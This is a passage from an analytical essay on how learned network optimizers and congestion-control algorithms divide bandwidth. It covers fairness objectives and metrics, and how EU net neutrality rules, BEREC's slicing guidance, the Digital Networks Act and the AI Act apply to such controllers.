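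The reward does not refer to money or to named applications. But the operator sets the targets and weights, and a database in the core network assigns each phone to a slice with a service type and a priority level. A film in a slice with a target of 5 Mbit/s causes no speed regret at that speed, even if it needs 25 Mbit/s. A low target therefore slows an application as effectively as a low weight, and it looks much more like a technical choice.

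### Five answers for two users

Suppose two users share one cell. With all the airtime, user A could get 20 Mbit/s and user B, who has a weaker signal, only 5. If A gets a fraction *t* of the airtime and B gets the rest, A's speed is 20*t* and B's is 5(1 − *t*).

The simplest objective is total throughput, the sum of the speeds. Each unit of airtime moves four times as much data for A as for B, so the optimizer gives A all the airtime.

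Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the speeds, as in the scheduler for the four households. Here that sum is log 20 + log *t* + log 5 + log(1 − *t*). Log 20 and log 5 are constants, so the optimum is *t* = 1/2 however strong each signal is. A gets 10 Mbit/s and B gets 2.5. If A's logarithm has a weight of 3, the optimum moves to *t* = 3/4 and the speeds to 15 and 1.25 Mbit/s.

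Max-min fairness makes the lowest speed as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Here it equalises the speeds at 4 Mbit/s, which requires giving B 80% of the airtime.

All three belong to the alpha-fair family, in which the optimizer maximises the sum of

*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over the users' speeds *x*, with log *x* taking the formula's place at α = 1. Setting α to 0 gives total throughput, and as α grows the result approaches max-min fairness. In this cell, the ratio of A's airtime to B's is 4^((1−α)/α), so at α = 2 user A gets a third of the airtime.

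Jain's index condenses an allocation into one number, (Σ*x*)² / (*n* Σ*x*²), which is 1 when all *n* speeds are equal and 1/*n* when one user has everything. The harm measure of Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, compares each user's speed with what that user would get alone. If the speed alone is *x* and the speed under competition is *y*, the harm is (*x* − *y*)/*x*. They designed it for congestion control, but the arithmetic works for a cell as well:

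| Objective | A | B | Total | Jain's index | Harm to A | Harm to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total throughput (α = 0) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional, A weighted 3 | 15 | 1.25 | 16.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Proportional (α = 1) | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| α = 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Max-min | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

(Speeds in Mbit/s.)

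Jain's index ranks max-min fairness first, whereas harm is equal under proportional fairness, where each user loses exactly half. A provider accused of favouring A could defend the split of 10 and 2.5 as equal treatment, while B could object that A gets four times as much, and both would be correct. This dispute would not arise on the four households' wired link, where a megabit uses the same capacity whoever receives it, so proportional and max-min fairness give the same split. The two differ again when traffic crosses several full links. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) uses a chain of three 100 Mbit/s links, with one connection crossing all three and one more on each link. Max-min fairness gives every connection 50 Mbit/s, while proportional fairness gives the long one 25 and the others 75 each.

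Jain's index also doesn't account for how much speed people asked for, so the equal-weight split among the four households scores only 0.79 even though the film and the call got all the speed they needed. It doesn't show which side got less, either, and Ware and colleagues point out that a 90 to 10 split scores 0.61 whichever side gets the 90. Unequal speeds may also matter less than these numbers suggest. *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness* (Zapletal and Kuipers, 2023) found that unequal rates do not by themselves slow connections down.

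An investigator cannot infer the optimizer's objective from the speeds alone. The split of 15 and 1.25 comes from tripling A's weight under proportional fairness, but equal weights with α of about 0.56 produce it too. Tripling the weight favors one customer, while lowering α reflects a general preference for efficiency. To tell them apart, the investigator has to change the inputs deliberately.

### Side effects of the objective

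Maximizing total throughput leaves user B with nothing, even though the objective does not refer to B or to weak signals. The effects of more complicated objectives are harder to spot.

xSlice, for example, includes a reward term for saving spectrum, so that a lightly loaded cell keeps blocks free for new phones. Once every session meets its targets, regret is zero and only this term affects the reward, so the highest-scoring policy gives each slice just enough and leaves the rest idle. This is throttling without congestion, as in the Comcast case. The term also gives a larger reward for taking a block from a small slice than from a large one. With *C* = 1, cutting a slice from 4 blocks to 3 raises the reward by 0.05, while cutting one from 20 to 19 raises it by about 0.002. Regret counters this when sessions miss their targets, but its strength depends on the weights, and the operator might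 well give a small slice low ones.

Learned congestion control can produce unequal shares of bandwidth when its objective leaves out other people's traffic. For example, Aurora's reward for each interval is 10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss, all measured on its own connection. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024), which introduced Astraea, attributed the unfairness of earlier systems to objectives that don't align with fairness and to training on one connection at a time.

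In *Fair-Aurora*, a student project that used a simple simulator, Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried to fix Aurora's reward by adding a penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share. They then tested the modified Aurora against an unmodified one. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 2 lifted Jain's index from 0.81 to 0.88, but raising it to 5 dropped the index to 0.64, with the modified connection taking 3.1 Mbit/s and leaving 0.4 for its competitor. They suspect that the connection learned to speed up before its competitor arrived, when the penalty did not yet apply, and then kept its speed. They trained each setting only once, so the exact turning point means little. Still, a provider could add a fairness term in good faith and get a less fair policy.

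In the same project, unmodified Aurora ran 9.5 times as fast as a Cubic connection on the same link. The harm to Cubic was only 0.24, so Cubic would have been slow on that link anyway. A reader who saw only the ratio might think Aurora had taken nearly all of Cubic's capacity.

### Revenue and churn in the reward

An operator could also reward its optimizer for keeping customers, for example by weighting the logarithm of each user's speed by the income it expects to lose if poor service drives that user away. If A pays €60 a month, B pays €20, and both are equally likely to leave, the weights are 3 to 1 and B's speed falls from 2.5 Mbit/s to 1.25. The result would be the same if both paid €20 but A were three times as likely to leave because a rival had just built a mast nearby. Verizon's 2014 plan openly distinguished between customers by price plan. A churn term could have the same effect,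 or disadvantage neighbourhoods with no competing network, without mentioning price plans or neighbourhoods.

If the operator instead used next month's revenue as the reward and let training determine the rest, no file would contain the 3. If customers who watch the provider's own video service spend more and stay longer, the policy might also learn to keep that service running smoothly on a full cell. The provider's own service would then get preferential treatment for a commercial reason, even though no publisher had paid for priority and no employee had ordered it.

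### Inputs that stand in for a group

A policy can treat applications differently without knowing their names. The nine measurements in xSlice don't include application names, but the system also receives each session's slice, which depends on the type of service. Traffic patterns can also reveal the type of service. A video player fetches a few seconds of video at a time, so its traffic comes in bursts, while a call produces a small, steady stream. A policy that learns to hold back bursty sessions slows video, whether or not anyone intended that. Such a policy would need neither deep packet inspection nor a list of applications that a regulator could ask to see.

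Signal quality can likewise be a proxy for a group of customers. User B in the example might live at the edge of a village, work in a basement or own an old phone. An optimizer that favours strong signals for efficiency then disadvantages rural or poorer customers as a group, even if its designers considered only radio conditions.

Distance can have a similar effect on the companies that send the traffic. Illick and colleagues write in *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays* that the time signals take to travel fundamentally shapes how congestion control divides capacity. Mazilu and colleagues tested this by letting two connections compete, one with a round trip of 20 milliseconds and the other with a round trip of up to 200. With Vivace, an algorithm that keeps testing small changes to its own speed, the connection with the shorter round trip dominated,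 probably because Vivace makes one adjustment per round trip and so the nearer connection adjusts more often. Large content companies can afford servers close to their customers, which small ones often cannot, so a delay-sensitive algorithm can favour large companies even if it contains no information about size.

### Conditions missing from the training data

A learned policy can share capacity well under conditions like those it was trained on and badly under others. Astraea is the clearest example, because its reward includes fairness. It was trained on links of up to 100 Mbit/s, where it shares capacity almost perfectly among three connections. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* that it no longer does so on a 350 Mbit/s link.

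They also explain why this is hard to fix. For shares to even out, a connection that holds a lot of capacity has to respond more cautiously to congestion than one that holds little. The model therefore needs its own speed as an input, but on a faster link that speed is outside the range it trained on. When the team retrained Astraea without the speed inputs, it could hardly learn to share capacity even under its training conditions.

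The Jury system splits the control of connection speeds between a learned model and a hand-written formula. The model receives only signals that are the same for every connection on the full link, such as changes in delay and loss, and produces a range of permitted speed changes. The formula, which anyone can read, ensures fairness by picking a point in that range, lower for connections that already have a large share.

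Mazilu and colleagues independently tested several published models, running 6,270 connections over 404 hours on emulated networks. Astraea shared capacity fairly when round trips took 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range it was trained on, and less fairly at 160 to 200. They found that the code for Astraea's original tests had switched on fair queuing, in which the network itself splits capacity evenly, which would make any algorithm look fairer than it is.

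The models behaved very differently when competing with Cubic. Orca had been presented as fair, partly because it combines learning with Cubic, but on links with small buffers it reached up to about 100 times the speed of the average Cubic connection. Astraea had the opposite problem on links with large buffers. Cubic fills the buffer, which increases delay, and Astraea gives up nearly all its capacity because its reward penalises delay. A company that adopted Astraea could find its service starved by competitors using older software, even though neither they nor the internet provider would be at fault.

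The controller in *PolicyCache* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid the gap between training and use by learning afresh within each connection, without carrying over a policy from others. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) put large language models in control of three competing connections. In one design the connections' speeds swung widely and never settled, while in a more flexible one they converged to nearly equal shares. *FRCC* (2026) notes that several hand-written algorithms, including BBR, can also starve connections when delays fluctuate, and presents a controller with a mathematical limit on unfairness, which training alone does not provide.

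An internet provider's training data might lack examples from a rural cell, a rare phone or a new application. Rogers's equipment slowed games because it treated unknown traffic as file sharing, a rule that investigators could at least state once they had found it. A learned policy may have no consistent default for unfamiliar traffic, so it could treat two new applications quite differently.

### Unequal shares without any action by the provider

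Some services take more bandwidth than others even when the provider treats every packet alike. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, describe a system that has tested this since 2022. It runs two live services at once over a link that the team controls, set to 8 or 50 Mbit/s, for ten minutes at a time and at least ten times per pair. It reports each service's throughput as a percentage of its max-min fair share, which is usually half the link, or less for a service that needs less.

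The losing service got 72% of its fair share on average. Even when a service competed with a copy of itself, the losing copy got 88%. Mega, a file-sharing service, was the most aggressive. At 50 Mbit/s, a OneDrive download that competed with Mega got 16% of its fair share. YouTube was among the least aggressive, and at 8 Mbit/s most of its competitors got more than their fair share, 117% on average. Mega and YouTube both use versions of BBR, so the congestion control algorithm does not explain the difference. Mega opens five connections and waits until all five have finished a piece of the file before starting on the next, which produces bursts. Dropbox, which also uses BBR, recovers between the bursts, but services with older algorithms cannot.

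Philip and colleagues tested 12 services from one site over wired connections, mostly between June and September 2023. They caution that the averages do not represent the whole internet, and they do not blame the winners, since a service can lose by backing off too easily, as YouTube tends to. When they told companies about poor results, most of the engineers were surprised.

A neutrality investigator who compares the speeds of two live services on a full link could therefore find a large gap even if the network is neutral. Replay tests avoid this problem because the same server sends both the original and the control. A learned allocator could also reproduce the imbalance if a provider trains it on past traffic and treats each service's recorded speed as its demand. Mega's five connections would then look like a greater need for capacity, and the allocator might reserve that capacity for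 Mega even after Mega's software changes.

Perfect equality is too strict a test for the senders' algorithms, since hardly any pair of services achieves it. Ware and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a new algorithm should be acceptable if it harms existing traffic no more than that traffic already harms itself. The IETF's congestion control group now asks a similar question about new proposals. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (2026), Ware, Zhang and colleagues refined the measure by subtracting the harm that equal sharing would cause. When a fourth connection joins three others, each of the three would lose a quarter of its speed under equal sharing, so only a larger loss counts against the new connection. They found that the current version of BBR treats Cubic much better than the first version did, but that in some conditions it is no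 better.

In their white paper, Philip and colleagues suggest that companies set a minimum standard for their own algorithms and promise to fix violations by a deadline. For example, a company could commit to keeping every competing service at or above 25% of its proportionally fair share, and to fixing any breach within 180 days. The scheme is voluntary, and they leave open whether regulators should be involved. They add that, when they wrote the paper, Mega had not fixed the behaviour they reported in 2024.

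## Applying the exemption to a learned optimizer

Suppose a European mobile provider puts a learned controller on its live network. Like xSlice, the controller divides each cell's spectrum among slices and is rewarded for bringing each session closer to its slice's targets for speed, delay and errors. The provider adds a small reward for keeping customers who seem likely to leave. A classifier trained on past traffic sorts each connection into a slice. Both programs keep learning while they run. Unlike in the cases against Comcast, Rogers, Verizon and Deutsche Telekom, nobody has written the rule that decides whose traffic to slow, but an investigator still has to apply the European exemption.

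Such a system is plausible. In June 2026 Telefónica in Germany and the supplier Blue Planet presented a proof of concept in which AI agents help to design slices, according to Computer Weekly's *Blue Planet, Telefónica unveil AI-powered 5G slicing design proof of concept* (2026). The closest official text is BEREC's draft guidance on slicing, also from June 2026. BEREC does not discuss controllers that learn, but they are unlikely to escape the regulation for that reason, since BEREC extends its approach to comparable techniques in 4G and fixed networks. BEREC (2026) took comments until 6 August, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

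### Revenue in the reward

Reasonable management may not rest on commercial considerations, and the regulation sets no threshold below which they are allowed. A churn term in the optimizer's objective therefore fails the exemption if it changes how the network treats anyone's traffic, however small its weight. The weight also doesn't reliably indicate how large the effect is.

Suppose two customers have equally strong signals and could each get 20 Mbit/s alone. A pays €60 a month and B pays €20. If the controller maximises total throughput, every division of the airtime gives the same total, so there is no technical reason to choose one over another. If the objective also includes a reward of 0.001 × speed × monthly payment for each customer, giving A all the airtime adds 1.2 points and giving it all to B adds 0.4, so A gets everything. Under proportional fairness, raising A's weight by 1%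 only moves the split from 10 and 10 Mbit/s to 10.05 and 9.95.

An investigator should therefore compare the controller's shares with and without the churn term. This takes several training runs of each version, because two runs with identical settings can differ. If the shares stay the same, the provider loses nothing by deleting the term. If they change, the change has no technical basis, and under the *Telenor* judgment a regulator needs no further proof of a commercial motive. The American wording is looser, because a provider could argue that a controller with a 1% commercial weight is still "primarily" technical. That argument should fail in the first cell, where even a tiny weight determines the shares.

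A low speed target for the slice that carries a rival's video would slow that video just as effectively as the churn term, so deleting the term is not enough to show that the controller complies. The *Telenor* test also covers the speed target, because the investigator only has to ask whether a technical difference explains it.

The analysis changes if A has bought a plan that promises priority. BEREC accepts internet plans of different quality on different slices, provided that each plan applies regardless of application and that the better plan does not push other customers below what their contracts promise. The second condition is no real barrier on mobile networks, as epicenter.works objected in its *Consultation Response* (2026), because the law requires mobile contracts to promise so little. Priority based on a churn score is even harder to justify than priority based on a plan, since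 A has bought nothing and B loses speed because of a prediction about A.

Operators may reply that keeping customers happy is not the same as selling priority. *Net Fatality* (Howard, 2026), a study funded by the British operator Virgin Media O2, uses the example of a map that stalls as a driver reaches a junction. Howard argues that operators know such moments drive customers away and would give map data priority to earn loyalty, not extra revenue. *Telenor* makes this distinction irrelevant, but the example exposes a gap in the exemption, which is based only on what the traffic technically needs and so does not cover urgency that comes from the driver's situation.

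### Categories that a classifier learned

The provider is responsible for its traffic categories whether an engineer or a classifier created them. BEREC's guidelines group applications by the network performance they need, whereas a classifier that learns from packet sizes and timing groups them by how similar their traffic looks. A cloud game and a live broadcast can look alike because both are continuous video, but a delay that makes the game unplayable would hardly bother the broadcast's viewers.

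Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on small applications. Suppose the classifier recognises 98% of calls made with established apps and 70% of calls made with a new one that carries 1% of all calls. Its overall accuracy is 97.7%, yet 30% of the new app's calls wait in the queue with the downloads. Judged by results, this breaks the rules, because equivalent applications get different treatment. The provider therefore has to test the classifier on each application, including small ones. Rogers had promised to test only the ten most popular games.

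The rules fit the classifier's method less well. According to epicenter.works, the main guidelines expect a provider to identify categories from information that the application supplies, for example in packet headers. A classifier instead infers the category from the traffic's behaviour, so a developer who could have corrected a wrong header label has no obvious way to correct a wrong inference.

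Howard expects AI agents to strain fixed categories further. He imagines an electrician on a video call with a client while an AI agent sends video of the fault to a diagnostic service. Both streams have the same technical needs, but the call should get priority in this case, while the agent's traffic should in others. He finds it "extremely unclear" whether the rules would let a provider reclassify applications from one moment to the next, and he accepts that neutrality rules are meant to stop providers from treating similar applications differently.

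The customer-controlled slices in BEREC's draft offer a partial solution, since the electrician could put the call on a low-delay slice and leave the agent on the ordinary one. Howard objects that controls on a device cannot detect congestion elsewhere in the network, but with slices the device only signals a preference and the network carries it out. Slices also seem to cover his example of a street-food seller who wants to buy priority for a payment app on a busy market day but, according to Howard, cannot under today's rules. Howard writes about the United Kingdom, where Ofcom's guidance applies instead of BEREC's, but both bodies interpret essentially the same regulation.

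Requiring customer choice leaves little room for a learned controller. BEREC wants the decision about which application gets the fast slice to rest "exclusively with the end-user", so a controller that guesses this from a customer's habits has to qualify as reasonable management. epicenter.works wants BEREC to add that a provider that assigns traffic itself must first show that letting customers assign it would not work equally well. Howard is probably right that many customers would rather not adjust settings, and they would lose some convenience under this rule.

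### Inference from encrypted traffic

A classifier that uses only packet sizes and timing never reads the data inside packets, so it complies with the ban on monitoring specific content. It may still infer which service a customer is using, and the exemption does not address this kind of inference.

epicenter.works asked BEREC for a chapter on privacy, mainly because decisions about particular applications could require reading beyond the headers. The European consumer organisation BEUC made an argument that reaches further. In BEUC's *Response to BEREC's consultation* (2026), the group argues that operators need no personal data to manage traffic and should not process metadata (data about a communication, such as when it took place) for unspecified purposes. But this argument relies on EU privacy law, so a neutrality regulator may not be the authority that can act on it.

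Training a classifier, however, requires examples with correct labels, and the easiest way to label live traffic is to read the website name in the opening message of each connection. A provider that did this to its customers would be monitoring content during training, even if the finished classifier never looked at any. It could avoid this by recording traffic from its own test phones, much as the Wehe team records the apps it replays. An investigator should therefore ask how the provider labeled its training data.

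### Optimisation that never stops

A provider may not keep a measure in place longer than necessary. For permanent queueing rules, BEREC looks at when they affect traffic. The same approach would keep a controller that makes a hundred decisions a second from passing trivially because no single decision lasts, or failing automatically because the controller never switches off. This means checking how often the controller gave a slice less than the slice's traffic could use, and whether the cell was full at the time. A controller rewarded for leaving spectrum idle, like the one in xSlice, could easily fail this check on a quiet cell.

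The exemption is harder to apply to a controller that keeps learning. A provider needs evidence that its measure achieves the stated aim, but evidence about Monday's policy may not hold for Friday's. Neither the regulation nor the draft specifies when an updated controller counts as a new measure. A regulator could limit how far the shares may move before the provider must repeat its assessment. The problem is worse under the Canadian framework, which requires providers to announce a practice 30 days ahead. A provider whose controller changes every night could comply only by announcing limits within which the controller would stay.

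### Disclosure when the provider cannot state the rule

The provider in this example hides nothing, but it does not know how its controller decides. The European transparency duty mostly concerns effects, so the provider can meet much of it by testing the controller and publishing the results, such as how much speed each kind of traffic loses on a full cell. It can also publish the targets, the weights and the list of inputs, all of which people chose. It cannot supply a complete rule, and the regulation does not settle how much testing makes up for that. Publishing a confident description without testing would repeat Rogers's mistake.

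The Digital Networks Act could make this gap harder to fill. Article 96 of the Commission's proposal would bar member states from adding their own stricter duties on the information that providers publish, which might rule out a national duty to publish an optimizer's targets and weights. In its June position on net neutrality in the Act, BEREC (2026) asked legislators to let member states keep or introduce more protective measures. BEREC also disagrees with Cullen International's summary, which described the Act's reporting duties as lighter, and expects those duties to add work for providers, especially small ones, and for regulators.

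### Specialised services and borrowed capacity

A provider can avoid many of these questions by moving a service out of internet access altogether. To qualify as a specialised service, the service must need a specific level of quality that internet access cannot assure, and it must not serve as a replacement for internet access. The network must have enough capacity to carry it in addition to internet access, and the general quality of internet access must not suffer. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) answered the draft in vzbv's *Protecting the Open Internet in the Age of Network Slicing* (2026), and its views on BEREC's examples largely match those of epicenter.works:

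| Service on a slice | BEREC's preliminary view | epicenter.works and vzbv |
|---|---|---|
| Better internet access for a company's staff | Likely allowed, as internet access | Agree |
| Virtual-reality glasses for one museum exhibition | May qualify as a specialised service | Disagree |
| A subscription for all immersive applications | Comparable to better internet access, so must be application-agnostic | Agree, but doubt that ordinary access is too poor |
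| A subscription for one partner's virtual-reality app | Likely not allowed | Agree |
| Cameras in a crowded stadium | May qualify if capacity is sufficient | Agree |
| Remote control of a crane | Likely allowed | Agree |

The museum is the main point of disagreement because virtual reality already works over ordinary internet access, if less well. Both groups argue that benefiting from a guarantee is not the same as needing one, and that otherwise almost any application could qualify. Their reading of the recitals is the better one, since the recitals require optimisation to be objectively necessary and not just a way to rank one service above comparable ones. BEREC does require the provider to show that a better internet plan would not be enough, which should exclude many weak claims. A provider that uses a learned controller cannot leave it to training to decide whether a service needs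 optimisation. Training may show that a service scores better on its own slice, but this is only evidence that the service benefits from the slice.

Dynamic slicing makes the capacity condition harder to check, though BEREC suggests that it also makes the condition easier to meet, since slices can share unused capacity. vzbv replies that more efficient sharing does not add capacity, and wants specialised services to use only what internet customers do not need at that moment and to return it automatically and immediately. epicenter.works asks for much the same.

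Suppose a cell carries 100 Mbit/s, internet customers use 60, and a specialised service borrows the other 40. Internet demand then rises to 90. Under vzbv's rule, the service would have to return 30 at once. But if the controller loses five points for every megabit the service misses and one point for every megabit internet customers miss, it would lose 150 points by returning the 30 and 30 points by keeping it. It will therefore keep the capacity for as long as the shortage lasts. The provider can prevent this by making the return a constraint, which the controller cannot trade against its reward. Of the critics' proposals, vzbv's rule is probably the most useful for learned systems, because a regulator can check compliance from cell records without understanding the controller's policy.

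BEREC also treats a loss of quality as acceptable if it lasts only as long as a specific event, such as a concert. The Belgian operator Proximus ran three slices at once during one such event, a football match in Brussels on 6 June with tens of thousands of spectators, according to Telecompaper's *Proximus hits 5G milestone with three simultaneous network slices*. Both groups object that concerts and matches are planned and take place at fixed venues, so operators can add capacity in advance. vzbv adds that regulators should look at customers in the affected cells rather than the network's average. This matters for a controller whose reward sums over many cells, because it can raise the total by worsening service for the crowd in one of them.

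In the draft, BEREC considers the risk to internet access negligible if the provider keeps its contracts and nobody has observed a loss of quality. But monitoring appears to be optional, as vzbv notes, and a provider that does not monitor quality will not observe a loss. vzbv wants BEREC to state that a provider's own assessment creates no presumption that it complies.

### Do the rules hold networks back?

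Howard argues that the whole exercise is unnecessary and expensive. British mobile revenue fell from £21 billion in 2014 to £14.1 billion in 2024, in constant prices, while operators face large bills for 5G. He estimates that without neutrality rules they could earn between £174 million and £871 million more a year from new services, and make a one-off saving of £384 million through more efficient networks. He calculates that this money could fund an 8% to 31% increase in investment. His highest revenue estimate is five times his lowest, so the figures depend heavily on his assumptions about what customers would buy.

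His complaint about procedure is stronger. To make an app a specialised service, a small developer would have to negotiate with each of Britain's three networks, which would each have to judge the legal risk and keep checking whether the app still qualified. He considers this far too slow for AI agents, whose traffic nobody can predict. BEREC's draft allows operators a reasonable period to phase out a service that no longer qualifies, but they would still have to keep checking.

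The claim that the rules block slicing in general is weak. In August, with neutrality rules in force, EE, a British operator owned by BT, began selling consumers and small firms a slice that gives eligible users priority at busy times (Pearce, 2026, *EE enters the Fast Lane with commercial network slicing launch*). But the slice favours users rather than particular apps, so it does not answer Howard's argument about maps and payments.

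BEUC sees few if any regulatory barriers and blames a lack of demand, citing the metaverse, which companies promoted heavily and few consumers wanted. It is less critical of the draft than the other two groups. It finds the operators' obligations clear and does not accuse BEREC of loosening them, but it asks for maximum bandwidths for specialised services and for time limits on a "use it or lose it" basis. Howard notes that Japan, South Korea and China have done without strict neutrality laws and have seen no major disruption to customers. But in its January analysis of the Act, epicenter.works used such countries to argue that the rules are not what holds specialised services back, since these services are not common where there are no rules.

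### The Commission's power under Article 93(6)

The Digital Networks Act may let the Commission, rather than BEREC, decide part of this argument. Article 93(6) would give the Commission power to clarify the rules on specialised services through implementing acts, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a law. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Digital Networks Act*, Henna Virkkunen presented this mechanism as key to products that rely on slicing and expected some benefit for cloud services and AI.

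epicenter.works objects that the Commission acts politically, lacks the regulators' expertise, and could override BEREC's guidelines without a vote in Parliament. BEREC would prefer to keep the matter within its own guidelines. If the power stays, it wants the Commission to obtain a BEREC opinion first and take "utmost account" of it. Some governments have doubts too. Delegations questioned the reliance on implementing acts because of the effect on national flexibility, according to the Council's progress report. The mobile industry's lobby group, the GSMA, wants the Act to withdraw more of the neutrality rules, as Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act* reports.

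The power could be useful for regulating learned controllers. For example, the Commission could require them to return borrowed capacity within a fixed time, and update that limit without reopening the whole Act. It could equally adopt the looser reading of "necessary" that the critics fear. The power also covers only specialised services, while a single controller divides a cell's capacity between those services and ordinary internet traffic. A Commission act would govern one part of the controller's policy and BEREC's guidelines the other, even though giving capacity to one type of traffic takes it from the other.

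### Optimizers outside telecoms

The exemption does not bind a company that uses a learned optimizer to rank job applicants or allocate computing power. Each part of the exemption needs its own argument before anyone applies it to these uses.

The case for putting the burden on the operator applies widely, because the operator has the logs and the weights and can retrain the system, while the person who lost out sees only the result. A closed list of accepted purposes is also worth copying, since without one an operator can call any outcome efficient after the fact. The list's contents would have to change, because congestion is irrelevant to a system that ranks applicants.

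The requirement to use the least intrusive means is harder to apply to other systems because it needs a neutral alternative for comparison. On a full link, that alternative is an even split. A cloud company rationing scarce AI chips can similarly serve requests in the order they arrive or divide capacity equally. But a system that ranks applicants exists to treat them differently, so an investigator can only compare one ranking with another. Time limits are also hard to apply to ranking systems, because they suit measures that respond to a temporary shortage and a ranking system runs all year.

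The ban on commercial considerations does not automatically apply to other businesses. A shop may favour its best customers, but an internet provider may not, because it controls the line through which its customers reach everything else. Tom Wheeler, who challenged Verizon's 2014 plan as FCC chairman, traces this duty to English common law in *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (Brookings, 2024). Under that law, a ferry operator could no longer turn away a farmer's crop to please the local lord. In 1860 Congress applied the same idea to the transcontinental telegraph, which had to send messages "impartially" and in the order received. Wheeler invokes this duty to argue for protecting people's access to AI services over the internet, and treats oversight of the large AI companies as a separate need.

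Howard disputes that British operators have this kind of control, since customers of an operator that misbehaved would switch to a rival. That assumes they would notice, but vzbv reports that consumers often do not know when a provider gives some traffic priority. Optimizers elsewhere can be judged by whether the people affected can switch and whether they could tell that they should. The only electricity network in a region, or an app store that most phone owners cannot avoid, might well owe a duty like the ferry operator's. An online shop with many rivals would not, even if it set its prices with a learned policy that nobody could read.

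## Legal powers to see inside a traffic management system

A regulator cannot judge a learned controller without material that only the provider holds, such as the controller's speed targets and weights, and records of what each slice received. Providers have little reason to volunteer it. European regulators have formal powers to demand much of this material, but American regulators mostly cannot do so until a provider misdescribes its network.

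### What European regulators can demand now

Under Article 5 of the European Union's regulation, a provider must give the national regulator, on request, any information relevant to its neutrality duties. That includes how it manages capacity and traffic, and its justification for each traffic management measure. The regulator sets the deadline and the level of detail, and can ask without first receiving a complaint. Each country sets its own penalties, which also cover breaches of Article 5, so a provider can be penalized for refusing to answer.

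Speed targets, weights and allocation records are clearly information about how a provider manages traffic. It is less clear whether "information" includes a working copy of the controller that the regulator can run. A regulator could instead order the provider to keep detailed logs or maintain a test copy, using its power to impose technical requirements and "other appropriate and necessary measures". The provider might reply that its written explanation already makes this unnecessary. No court seems to have settled the question.

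Article 4 requires customer contracts to explain how traffic management could affect quality and privacy, what speed and volume limits mean in practice for the applications customers use, and how any specialised service they buy could affect their internet access. Providers must also publish this information. Fixed-network contracts must give minimum and normal speeds, but mobile contracts need only give an estimated maximum and the advertised speed. None of these duties requires providers to publish the traffic management rules they apply. Member states may add their own monitoring and transparency duties.

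Regulators rarely look inside the equipment. BEREC (2025) asked 30 of them how they had monitored providers in the year to April 2025. For traffic management, 23 analysed complaints, 21 sent information requests and 16 read providers' published offers. Only nine used technical network monitoring to check the conditions of internet access. Six described additional methods, but none of these six mentioned examining a provider's software. France's regulator, for example, points users to Wehe, and Germany's follows up media reports.

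These methods work well when the unequal treatment is part of the offer. After a 2024 audit, Poland's regulator gave operators 30 days to stop signing contracts that include zero-rated services and two years to phase out existing ones. But contracts do not list the weights inside a controller, and a customer whose film stalls cannot tell that a weight is the reason, so offers and complaints are unlikely to reveal these weights.

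### What the Digital Networks Act would change

The Digital Networks Act, which is still under negotiation, would rewrite both articles. Under Article 94 of the Commission's proposal, providers would report on their traffic management and justify it every two years, using a common template from BEREC. The new article drops the phrase "at the request" and the regulator's right to set the level of detail. Regulators may still be able to ask questions under general telecoms powers, but the open-internet rules would no longer give them a specific right to do so.

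A routine report has the advantage of covering providers nobody has complained about. But a controller that retrains every night would go through about 730 versions between two reports. For the reports to be of much use, providers would have to include the targets, the weights and a history of changes, rather than describe their "measures" in general terms.

BEREC's main objection to the new reporting duty is the paperwork. In June it proposed keeping the present Article 5, including its on-request power, and changing it only to let regulators publish their own reports every two years instead of annually. If the new duty survives, BEREC wants providers below a minimum size to be exempt. Its proposal would also let regulators keep deciding how much detail providers must supply, which matters more for learned systems than the saving in paperwork.

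Article 96 would improve transparency by requiring providers to publish their information in machine-readable form and update it regularly, so researchers could track changes automatically. But Article 96(2) would bar stricter national rules. BEREC takes this to cover monitoring as well as published information, though the wording may be somewhat narrower, since it refers to "end-user protection provisions". A duty to give the regulator a test copy is not obviously such a provision, though a provider would argue that it is. BEUC's *Connecting the dots* (2026) recommends clauses that let member states keep or add protections, as the EU's data protection law does.

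BEREC's other objection is that Article 96 protects "consumers", whereas the current regulation protects "end-users", a term that includes businesses. Providers would therefore have no duty under this article to publish information about plans they sell only to companies, which are among the most likely buyers of network slices. The proposal extends its contract information rules to very small businesses, but not the duty to publish.

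The explanatory text has become weaker too. According to epicenter.works, 18 of the 19 net neutrality recitals have been removed. The remaining recital concerns transparency, but Diffchecker's *OIR vs DNA*, a side-by-side comparison of the two texts, shows that it has lost the passages that allowed member states to go further and directed regulators to enforce the transparency rules.

### Whether the AI Act applies

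The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, might seem to offer another way to inspect these systems, because developers of "high-risk" AI must document it and build in automatic logging. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Public telecoms networks count as critical digital infrastructure.

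However, a controller that divides capacity would rarely count as a safety component. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defines a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function or endangers people's health and safety, or property, if it fails. The Act's recitals give the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. They exclude components that serve only cybersecurity, so a learned filter against attack traffic would not qualify either.

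The Commission's draft guidelines do not widen the category much. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the entry for infrastructure a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026).

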